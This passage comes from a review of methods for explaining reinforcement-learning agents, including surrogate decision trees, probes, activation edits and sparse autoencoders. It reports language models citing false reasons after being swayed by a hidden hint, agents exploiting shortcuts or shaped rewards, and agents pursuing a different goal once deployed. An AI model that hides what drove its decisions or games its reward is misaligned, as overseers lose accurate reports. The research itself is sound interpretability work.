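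The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions, either straight after the lesson or one to two days later, when 30 people returned. Narayan nevertheless suggests in the abstract that wrong examples and explanations improve retention. This is based on a trend in which the group that only made predictions got slightly worse by the second test while the others improved. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of eight to twelve. Narayan estimates that a reliable test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

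The written explanations provide some support for the assumption about how viewers learn. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 reasoned mainly about the rewards and penalties attached to features, and these 15 tended to predict the robots' routes better than most of the others.

This kind of lesson works poorly with sparse reward. The key-and-door agent's reward has only one feature, the open door. One successful game shows that this feature has a positive weight, and further games add nothing about the reward. A viewer who has worked out the reward will still mispredict the agent if it has learned to go left when the key icon is missing. To prevent this, the lesson would need a game with the key on the right, which the teacher would include only if they already suspected that the agent might not look for the key.

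### Putting behaviour into words

Reading text is quicker than watching a video, and text can give a reason directly. Whether that reason is faithful depends on where the text comes from.

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills with values from the agent or from a model of it. For example, if an agent is trained to forecast its rewards step by step, a program could write "I went left because I expect to open the door in 31 steps with a probability of 50%". The numbers are as accurate as the forecast, but an engineer wrote the word "because" in advance, so it would appear even if the forecast had no effect on the action. Madumal and colleagues' explanations for StarCraft II similarly rely on a graph drawn by an expert.

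A network can also learn from people how to write explanations. Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves as they played Frogger, then trained a network to turn a game situation and an action into a similar explanation. Such a rationale describes why a person might have made the move, but it uses no information from inside the agent. Two agents that go left on the same screen would therefore get the same sentence, "I'm going to fetch the key", even if one had learned to find the key and the other to go left whenever the icon is missing. These rationales can make an agent more pleasant to work with, but they do not help anyone find its faults.

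Language models can summarise behaviour over many episodes. *From Actions to Words* (2025) proposes written summaries of an agent's whole policy and compares them with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a user study. These summaries can include ordinary behaviour that a highlights video leaves out, such as the useless climb up the ladder.

The language model needs a record it can read, so if the agent learns from images, another program first has to describe the screens. Anything that program omits will be missing from the summary. The language model may also fill gaps with details from similar games. In the log of the CoinRun agent's training levels, every successful run ended at the coin, which could easily lead the model to write "the agent collects the coin". The log is evidence that the agent runs right and ends up at the coin, but not that the coin is its goal. A user can ask for the episodes each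 sentence is based on, and someone with access to the simulator can test whether the sentence predicts what the agent does in new levels.

### When the agent writes out its reasoning

Some language-model agents that operate a browser from screenshots write out their reasoning before they click. Unlike the explanations above, this text comes from the same network that chooses the action. The network also receives the text as input when it chooses the click, so the reasoning can influence the decision. The key-and-door agent cannot write such text because its network outputs only six numbers.

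The text can still be an incomplete or wrong account of the decision. An agent booking a restaurant might write that it chose the one with the best reviews, when in fact it favours whatever is at the top of the list and the best-reviewed restaurant happened to be there. Similarly, researchers have observed language models change their answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint in it, then give other reasons without mentioning the hint.

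Training may not prevent this. If developers reward an agent only for completing its task, the text has to be useful for the task, but it doesn't have to list everything that affected the click. Rewarding text that people find convincing would not fix this either, because people can't tell from the text alone what is missing.

An engineer can check the restaurant example by moving the best-reviewed restaurant to the bottom of the list. If the agent then books the new first entry and again cites reviews, the stated reason is wrong. To test whether the written reasoning affects the click, the engineer can keep the screenshot the same and replace the reasoning with a sentence favouring the cheapest restaurant. If the agent's choice stays the same, the original sentence probably had little influence on it. This second test is weaker because the agent might never have written the replacement sentence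 itself.

Written reasoning is most useful to an end user when it describes the page. If the agent writes that the booking is for six people, a user who asked for two can stop it before it confirms. The user can't check "I chose this restaurant for its reviews" in the same way, because the page shows the reviews but not whether they affected the choice.

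## Replacing the network with a policy people can read

Clips and sentences describe a policy that people still cannot read. Developers can instead express the policy in a form that people can check, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. For the key-and-door agent, the first test might be whether the skull is less than 20 pixels away, and the answer would determine the next test.

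One way to get a readable policy is to train a neural network as usual and then fit a readable model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate it. The other is to train a readable policy, such as a decision tree, on the reward from the start. This is harder because training improves a network through many tiny changes to its weights, while changing one test in a tree can abruptly alter what the agent does in many states. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains trees directly, so no information is lost in converting a network to a tree.

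### Copying a network into a decision tree

The best-known method for making a surrogate is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works in five steps:

1. The trained network plays several games, and the program records each state together with the network's action.
2. The program gives each recorded state the weight $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network's policy. The weight measures how much the worst possible action would cost.
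3. The program draws a sample of the recorded states, favouring those with high weights, and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's actions.
4. The tree plays the next games. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, and the program looks up what the network would do in each of them.
5. The program adds these states to its records and repeats steps 2 to 4. At the end it keeps the best tree.

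The weight is the gap between the best and worst Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses to choose clips. The tree for the key-and-door agent therefore trains about a hundred times as often on a state where the agent is near the skull as on one where it is on empty floor.

Picking up the key also has a very low weight, because the formula assumes that the network takes over again after one wrong action. But a tree that repeats that mistake whenever it reaches the key will never open the door. Step 4 partly corrects for this, since a tree that gets stuck there adds many copies of that situation to the records.

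Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAGGER, an earlier method that repeats the same loop without the weights. They measured how many nodes (tests and final actions) a tree needs to reach a given score in Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The deep Q-network that the trees imitated also scored 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

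Software can also prove facts about a small tree that would be very hard to prove about a network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. After the researchers added one test at the top of the tree, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree would never lose.

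### Naming what is on the screen

Bastani and colleagues gave the Pong tree a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, while the network it imitated received images. A tree that took the key-and-door agent's 28,224 brightness values as input would contain tests such as "is pixel 3,412 of the latest frame darker than 0.4?". No single pixel shows whether there is a key, and if the skull moved slightly, the answers to many tests would change.

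Compressing the image first doesn't help if the resulting numbers have no names. For an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a formula that begins

$$f(x) = 7.37 + 0.000277\,x_2 - 0.000194\,x_4 - \dots$$

Anyone can calculate the result, but an end user cannot tell what $x_2$ represents on the screen. The Atari trees in *ReShap* (2026) have the same problem, because they test 16 unnamed features from a convolutional network. *ReShap*'s method produces readable tests for a simulated lunar lander, whose inputs are quantities such as speed and angle.

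An agent that learns from images therefore needs an object extractor, a program that turns each screen into a list of named objects with their positions. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides one for Atari games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) builds on it to introduce agents called SCoBots. In these agents, a program calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER turns the network into the tree that chooses the actions. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right if its signed distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

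OCAtari reads the objects from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera cannot do. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built INSIGHT, the system in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, to learn to find objects in the images instead. They collected about 10,000 frames per game and used existing vision models to mark and track the objects. They then trained a network to predict the objects' positions and refined it further using the reward. The policy is a set of equations over these positions. Because short equations are too limited to explore a game well, they used a neural policy to explore and trained the equations to imitate it at the same time.

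### A shortcut in Pong

Reading a tree can reveal mistakes in an agent that scores well. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tests in the tree of a SCoBot playing Pong, they found that it positioned its paddle based on its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are therefore over 99% correlated, and copying the opponent works almost as well as following the ball.

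The researchers tested this by making the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and the scores of ordinary networks trained on images did too. Those networks' saliency maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so a viewer could easily have concluded that the networks were tracking the ball. The tree showed which comparison its decision depended on, but the researchers needed the invisible paddle test to find the same weakness in the networks.

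Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new SCoBot could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle. This fix would be much harder with a network that receives pixels, because no single input represents the opponent.

Knowing what an agent responds to does not always make the right correction obvious. In the skiing game, the agent learned little from a large reward that arrived only at the end, so the researchers added a reward for being near the next two flags. The agent then stopped between the flags to keep collecting that reward, so the researchers had to reward speed as well.

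### Subgoals with names

A tree lists the conditions for an action but not its purpose. If the key-and-door agent's tree contains the rule "if there is no key icon, go left", the user still doesn't know that the agent has to fetch a key before it can open the door. A planner that uses named subgoals can supply this information, and it also helps an agent learn from sparse reward.

*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) combined such a planner with deep Q-networks in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The planner uses six places, including the key and the right-hand door, and rules for how the explorer can move between them. From these it derives 13 subtasks, such as "from the lower left ladder to the key, without the key". A separate policy for each subtask learns from images, with a reward of 1 for completing the subtask and −1 for losing a life. The planner learns which subtasks succeed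 at least 90% of the time, then searches for a better plan using those subtasks.

The agent reached the key after about 0.5 million samples, and after about 1.5 million it reliably collected all 400 points available in the room. An earlier hierarchical agent could not do so reliably after 2.5 million. The final plan has seven subtasks, which take the explorer down to the key, back up the same way and through the door. A user can see from the plan that the explorer walks away from the door to get the key first.

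Lyu and colleagues provided much of this explanation in advance by choosing the six places, writing the rules and programming the software that recognises the explorer, skull, ladders and platforms in the image. The plan doesn't explain individual jumps, because neural networks still carry out the subtasks. The name of a subtask can also mislead, since the policy for "to the key" may have learned to reach a fixed spot rather than the key.

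*Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same room to test a method that learns logical rules during training. The paper counts a method as interpretable if it can present its rules, which leaves open whether a user would understand them.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system in which a language model is given a game's manual and proposes skills, a reward for each skill and rules for choosing between them. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the complete rules are that the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close or no diver is available to rescue. In all other cases, it rescues a diver. A person still has to check the generated rules and adjust their thresholds, and neural networks control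 the steering and shooting.

### When the surrogate only imitates

If a company replaces its network with a tree, the tree's tests are the actual reasons for each action, provided the object extractor is accurate. If the company keeps the network and shows users the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong. Developers usually report how often the tree and the network agree, but this figure can be misleading about how well the tree describes a whole game.

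Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 95% of steps and its errors are independent. The probability that it reproduces a 100-step run is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%:

| Agreement per step | Probability of reproducing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 99.95% | 95.1% |

Real errors are seldom independent. If the key-and-door agent jumps on five of its 100 steps, a surrogate that never jumps could agree with it on the other 95 but would die on the skull in every game. It therefore helps to report agreement separately for each action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from an agent's behaviour, using terms that people define, and measure how well the rules for each action match what the agent does.

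Agreement can also be a poor measure of performance. Bastani and colleagues gave an example in which the states form a row, with a reward at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one through an exit near the left-hand end. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere except at the exit, but it passes the exit and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly the maximum, even though it disagrees with the best policy at almost every step.

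Even a surrogate whose output always matches the network's may rely on different information. If the key was on the left in every recorded game, testing the key's position fits the recordings as well as testing for the missing icon. The tree may therefore test the key's position although the network responds only to the missing icon. A user would then wrongly expect the agent to follow the key to a new place.

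The distinction could also matter under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. If a network rejects a job applicant and the employer explains the rejection with a tree that imitates the network, the applicant could object that the employer never used the tree to make the decision.

Deploying the tree avoids this objection, but the developers then have to test the tree itself. Tests of the original network don't count as evidence for the tree, because the tree can have faults of its own, as the simplified Pong showed.

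A company can also let the network choose among actions that a readable program allows. This program, called a shield, uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action and blocks any whose risk exceeds a limit. A single decision tree for a whole shield is usually too large to read, so Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split it into smaller trees. In their example, the shield stops a vehicle from keeping its speed when an obstacle is 4 metres ahead. One tree shows that the situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and a second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. A third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would come so close that even braking could not prevent a collision.

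These trees accurately explain why an action was forbidden, but not why the network chose one permitted action over another. The shield also needs a model that describes the environment with named quantities, so an agent that takes images as input again depends on an object extractor.

### Do readable policies perform worse?

In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) write that balancing performance and interpretability remains difficult. VIPER's trees suggest that the loss in performance can be small. The Pong tree performed as well as its network, and a tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189. But the robot's tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read.

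Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform on par with ordinary networks. These are some of their scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Game | SCoBot | Image network, same version of the game | Image network, older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Asterix | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
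| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |

On the same version, the SCoBots did better in five of these six games. Networks scored far higher in Asterix and Kangaroo on the older version, which is more predictable because it does not randomly repeat the player's last action. The researchers give no SCoBot scores for that version, so it is unclear whether the trees would have matched the networks' scores.

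The comparison also favours the SCoBots because they received nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory, while the networks had to learn from pixels. People also removed unhelpful information for the SCoBots and, in Kangaroo and Skiing, added rewards. Without this guidance, the SCoBots scored 2,777 in Kangaroo and did no better than the network in Skiing. In Boxing, however, the guidance seems to have lowered their score, which was 97.1 without it.

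Emunds and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the ordinary networks object lists too. NEXUS scored higher and rescued more divers in Seaquest, and it got further in Kangaroo. When the researchers removed all enemies from Seaquest, the versions with rules improved, while the ordinary networks did badly. The rule for fighting enemies switches off when there are none. But neural networks still carry out the skills in NEXUS, so these results give little evidence of how much performance would be lost by making the whole policy readable.

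These results do not show that a readable policy must perform worse once it has a good description of the screen. Getting that description is often the bigger problem. Delfosse and colleagues tested faulty object lists by hiding 5% of objects and shifting the others by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but the version they tested used a neural network instead of the tree. Object lists also leave out the walls of a maze, which matter in Ms. Pac-Man. For real-world video, Emunds and colleagues report that the vision model SAM2 is up to 90% accurate at outlining objects it was not specifically trained to find. Its errors could give a readable rule the wrong input.

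A simple policy can work in most situations but be too crude for a few. Deproost and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, each with its own linear formula. They use the original agent's value estimates to find states where a formula would choose a poor action, and add new regions there. A user needs to read only the formula for the current region. However, the formula's inputs must have names, and the number of regions can grow.

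### How large is too large?

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests. At ten seconds per test, a person would need over an hour to read it and would remember little of it. The running robot's tree has 4,878 tests, which would take more than 13 hours to read at the same pace. Following a single decision through the 769-node tree takes only about nine tests if the tree is well balanced, so it can give an end user a local explanation even when it is too large to serve as a global one.

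Emunds and colleagues compared the Seaquest rules in NEXUS with those in NUDGE, a system whose rules choose each individual action. NUDGE used 16 rules with 46 conditions and needed 23.6 checks per decision on average, while NEXUS used four rules and needed three checks. They note that this is well within the roughly seven items people can hold in working memory. But they did not test the rules on users, and their count leaves out the neural networks that carry out the skills. Another version of NEXUS has only two rules but is harder to understand, because it uses a learned value to choose when the rules allow several skills.

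A smaller tree isn't always easier to read. Some trees combine several quantities in one test, such as "0.4 times the distance minus 1.2 times the speed is more than 3". These trees need fewer tests, but Deproost and colleagues point out that each test is harder to read. Rules can be unreadable too. Saulières describes Neural Logic Machines, which learn logical rules in a form that people can't interpret without further processing.

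Another option is to cut off the tree's lower branches, but the shortened tree is a different policy. *ReShap* prints only the first three levels of tests in its trees, but reports scores and agreement with the network for the full trees. If users see only the short tree, the agent's developers should measure that tree's agreement with the network separately, because it simplifies a tree that is already an imitation of the agent.

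Luo and colleagues argue that a transparent policy may still be inaccessible to ordinary users, who would have to learn formal logic or work out what each variable stands for. They had GPT-4 translate INSIGHT's equations into plain language. Given only the equations, GPT-4 described the policy as complex and involving non-linear combinations of its inputs. Its explanations became more useful when the researchers also described the game and had it analyse the equations in stages. The explanations can still contain mistakes, but readers can check them against the equations, which would be impossible with only a network's unlabelled weights.

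## Examining what the network computes inside

Engineers can learn little from unlabelled weights alone, but they can also examine what the network computes with them. Each time the key-and-door agent receives its four frames, every unit in its network produces a number called an activation. Activations change with the screen, even though the weights are fixed after training. If the same pattern of activations appears whenever the character has the key, an engineer can alter that pattern and see whether the agent still heads for the door.

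### Reading a concept, then changing it

The test has three steps:

1. The engineer runs the agent through many games and records the 256 activations of the third layer on every screen. The game's memory supplies a label for each screen, "has the key" or "no key".
2. The engineer fits a probe, a simple model that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results.
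3. On a new screen, the engineer changes the activations until the probe gives the opposite answer. The network completes its calculation from the changed numbers, and the engineer checks whether the agent acts as predicted.

For the third step, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

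$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ lists the activations and $p$ lists the probe's weights. Suppose a probe for "no key" uses two activations, with weights 2 and −1. On a screen where the activations are 1 and 2, the score is 0. To raise it to 5, the formula changes the activations to 3 and 1. The key icon is still on the screen, but if the network uses this information, the agent should turn round and go back to the ledge.

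An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The icon is part of the input, so traces of it may reach the third layer even if nothing after that layer responds to them. The probe may also have detected something that accompanies the key, such as the bare ledge.

A large edit can also mislead researchers, because it may produce activations that no screen would cause, and that alone may make the agent behave oddly. Researchers therefore often compare its effect with that of a random edit of similar size.

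### Objects in a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun from one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time. They used a program to break down one layer's activations on a few thousand screens into a small number of recurring patterns, rather than choosing concepts in advance. They named each pattern after the parts of the screen where it was strongest, such as coins, enemies or buzzsaws. They then calculated how much each pattern raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success.

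The patterns explained some strange estimates. Once, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody could have found them by watching it play.

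To test their labels, the researchers changed the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
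| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly affected the intended hazard, which is good evidence for the labels. But buzzsaws caused far more failures when they were truly invisible than after the edit, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers could not blind it more than about halfway without damaging other abilities.

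They also found that the method depends on varied training. On average, two researchers judged 84% of the patterns interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20% in networks trained on 100. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on. Hilton and colleagues consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven. If the link holds, an engineer may find few recognisable patterns in the key-and-door agent, which trained in a single room. Such narrow training also makes an agent especially likely to have learned a shortcut.

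### Moving a goal inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' image-based agents. The agent had learned to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

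The researchers first looked at behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

About halfway through, the network produces 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the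 agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Sending it to places far from its usual route to the corner was harder. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one channel, but moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must contain other mechanisms that respond to cheese.

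### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a recurrent network that plays this game well. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it, or "never" if that would not happen. The probes did much better with the network's activations than with the board itself, which suggests that the network, not the probes, had worked out the information. When drawn as arrows, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to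 targets.

The researchers then tried to change these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. In each, they edited the activations to mark the short route "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe's edit | Box's route, random edit |
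|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan was in the network's memory rather than its values, so these results are consistent with Yau and colleagues' proof about what an agent's values can reveal. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

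Their tests used difficult levels from a standard collection, and they show how far prediction and influence can diverge. The F1 score in this table combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect probe would score 100%. The last two columns show how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended, on average and with the most favourable choice of edit:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
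|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The edits provide little evidence that the agent decides which box to move next and then acts on that decision, although someone who saw only the F1 scores might have told users that it does.

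However, a weak effect doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later inspected the same network's 96 channels one by one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The channels they found for the agent's direction changed its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the direction.

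In 59 of the channels, a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would move in a particular direction from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels remembered from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 channels chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also found that the network builds a plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

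Knowing where the plan is stored helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The 2024 study found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that giving the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

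### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for concepts that people might not know. They discarded any that another network could not learn from examples, and any that human games already covered. They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles chosen to illustrate the remaining concepts.

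All four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion, improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and small. With so few people, practice or chance could account for some of the improvement. Solving the puzzles also does not prove that a grandmaster has understood the concept in the form AlphaZero uses. The method is not a promising way to explain an agent to end users, since it was tested on some of the best chess players in the world.

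### How close are these agents to the key-and-door agent?

Only the CoinRun and maze agents learned from game images with a single rewarded event:

| Study | Input | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, CoinRun | Image of 64 by 64 pixels | Only for the coin |
| Mini and colleagues, maze | Image of the maze | Only for the cheese |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Image with one pixel per square | −0.1 per step, 1 for a box on a target, −1 for removing it, 10 for finishing |
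| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Symbolic board | Probably similar, since both teams followed the same earlier work |
| Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero | Symbolic board | Only for the result of the game |

The Sokoban images are close to symbolic boards. Each kind of object has its own colour and fills exactly one pixel, so the network doesn't have to work out which pixels belong to a box. The best evidence of plans comes from agents with simple inputs like these and frequent rewards, while the studies of agents most like the key-and-door agent found representations of objects and of a goal's location. A network that receives ordinary images may also store plans, but its channels may not line up as closely with the squares of a board.

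### Finding concepts without choosing them first

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Reading the units one by one is no substitute, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations $h$ into a list of features $z$, usually a much longer one, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises

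$$\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and the second term penalises active features, so that most are 0 on any given screen. Some versions simply keep the few largest features and set the rest to 0. People then look at the screens on which a feature is active and try to name it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features in image networks as hypotheses, to be tested by changing them.

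Sparse autoencoders brought no benefit for the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the 32 numbers for each square and found features such as "target" and "the agent will move up", but every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. The features for the agent's next action predicted it less well than the corresponding channels did, with F1 scores 5.9 percentage points lower on average. This network's units mix unusually few things together, so sparse autoencoders may be more useful for networks whose units mix more.

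More recent work applies sparse autoencoders to other kinds of agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses an agent that plays a game with hidden rules. The autoencoder's training objective includes a third term, which rewards features for predicting the agent's action scores. This favours features related to behaviour, but a feature can predict an action without causing it, so the features still need to pass the editing test.

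*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features associated with success or failure in models that control robots from images and written instructions. It uses 500 recorded task attempts and 2,048 features, at most 64 of which are active at once. These models often learn mainly from demonstrations, so findings about them may not carry over to agents trained on reward. But a feature that reliably appears before a failure would give a remote operator a useful warning even if it did not cause the failure.

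### Who can use the results

A developer who learns that the network mistakes a background shape for a coin can add such backgrounds to the training levels. An auditor with access to the weights can repeat an edit and check a company's claim about what the agent responds to. Both tasks take time because someone has to label the channels and then test the labels.

Being told that channel 55 is active doesn't help a passenger or a bystander. For the maze agent, a plain-language translation might read: "It usually goes to the cheese if the cheese is nearby, and otherwise tends to head for the top right-hand corner." This is easy to understand, but translating adds a new source of error. Even the statistical model behind the sentence, which uses exact distances, was wrong in about one maze in six. The word "usually" doesn't convey that error rate, which a user would need in order to know how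 far to rely on the sentence.

A plan could be easier to translate for an operator, because the program could draw the expected route as arrows over the camera image to show what the agent is likely to do next. The developers would have to compare the arrows with what the agent then does, separately for different moments. In the Sokoban network, the probe's F1 score was 51% when the agent began to walk in a circle, compared with 68% at similar points in other episodes. The arrows would therefore be less reliable when the agent's behaviour looked strange, which is when an operator would be most likely to consult them.

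### Can internal evidence settle what an agent pursues?

Mini and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can mislead, because an agent may seem to share its designers' goal during testing and then competently pursue a different one once deployed, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. On this view, only examining the computation inside the network can reveal the wrong goal before it matters.

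The Sokoban research gives some support for examining the network's internals. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan channels don't represent the length of a plan, even though its reward includes a penalty for every step. The agent tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, while the network is still building its plan. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Its ordinary play would also have fitted the simpler explanation that it compares the step penalties of each route.

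Researchers confirm what an activation means by changing it and watching what the agent does, so internal evidence depends on tests of behaviour. Finding a detector for an object doesn't establish the agent's goal. An agent could have a good coin detector and still run past the coin if the detector had little influence on its movements.

The larger problem is that researchers can miss relevant parts of a network. Hilton and colleagues disabled only about half of their network's ability to detect buzzsaws, and Mini and colleagues did not find every part of theirs that responds to cheese. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the Sokoban network compares competing plans. A year later, they described a mechanism by which the stronger of two plans suppresses the other. An auditor who relied on the first result would have wrongly concluded that the network does not compare plans.

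Internal evidence can therefore show that a particular mechanism influences an agent, as the edit that redirected the maze agent did, but it cannot yet rule out other goals. The maze network has 3.5 million weights and the Sokoban network has 1.29 million, far fewer than a model that operates a web browser. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description of the Sokoban network is the most detailed of any network of its complexity, but 21 of the network's 96 channels still have no label.

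## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

The explanation that the key-and-door agent goes left to fetch the key is false if the agent is responding to the missing key icon. But it still lets users predict where the agent will go in rooms with the key on the left. A printout of the agent's weights is completely faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. Explanations therefore need both tests that compare them with what the network does and tests that measure what people can do with them.

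### Randomising the weights

The test that Huber and colleagues first applied to their saliency maps works for any explanation of a network's actions. It has four steps:

1. Explain the network's actions on a fixed set of screens.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and explain the same actions on the same screens again.
3. Randomise the next layer too, and continue until no trained weights remain.
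4. Compare each new explanation with the original. They should differ greatly.

The test comes from research on image classifiers, where some kinds of map turned out to depend very little on what the network had learned.

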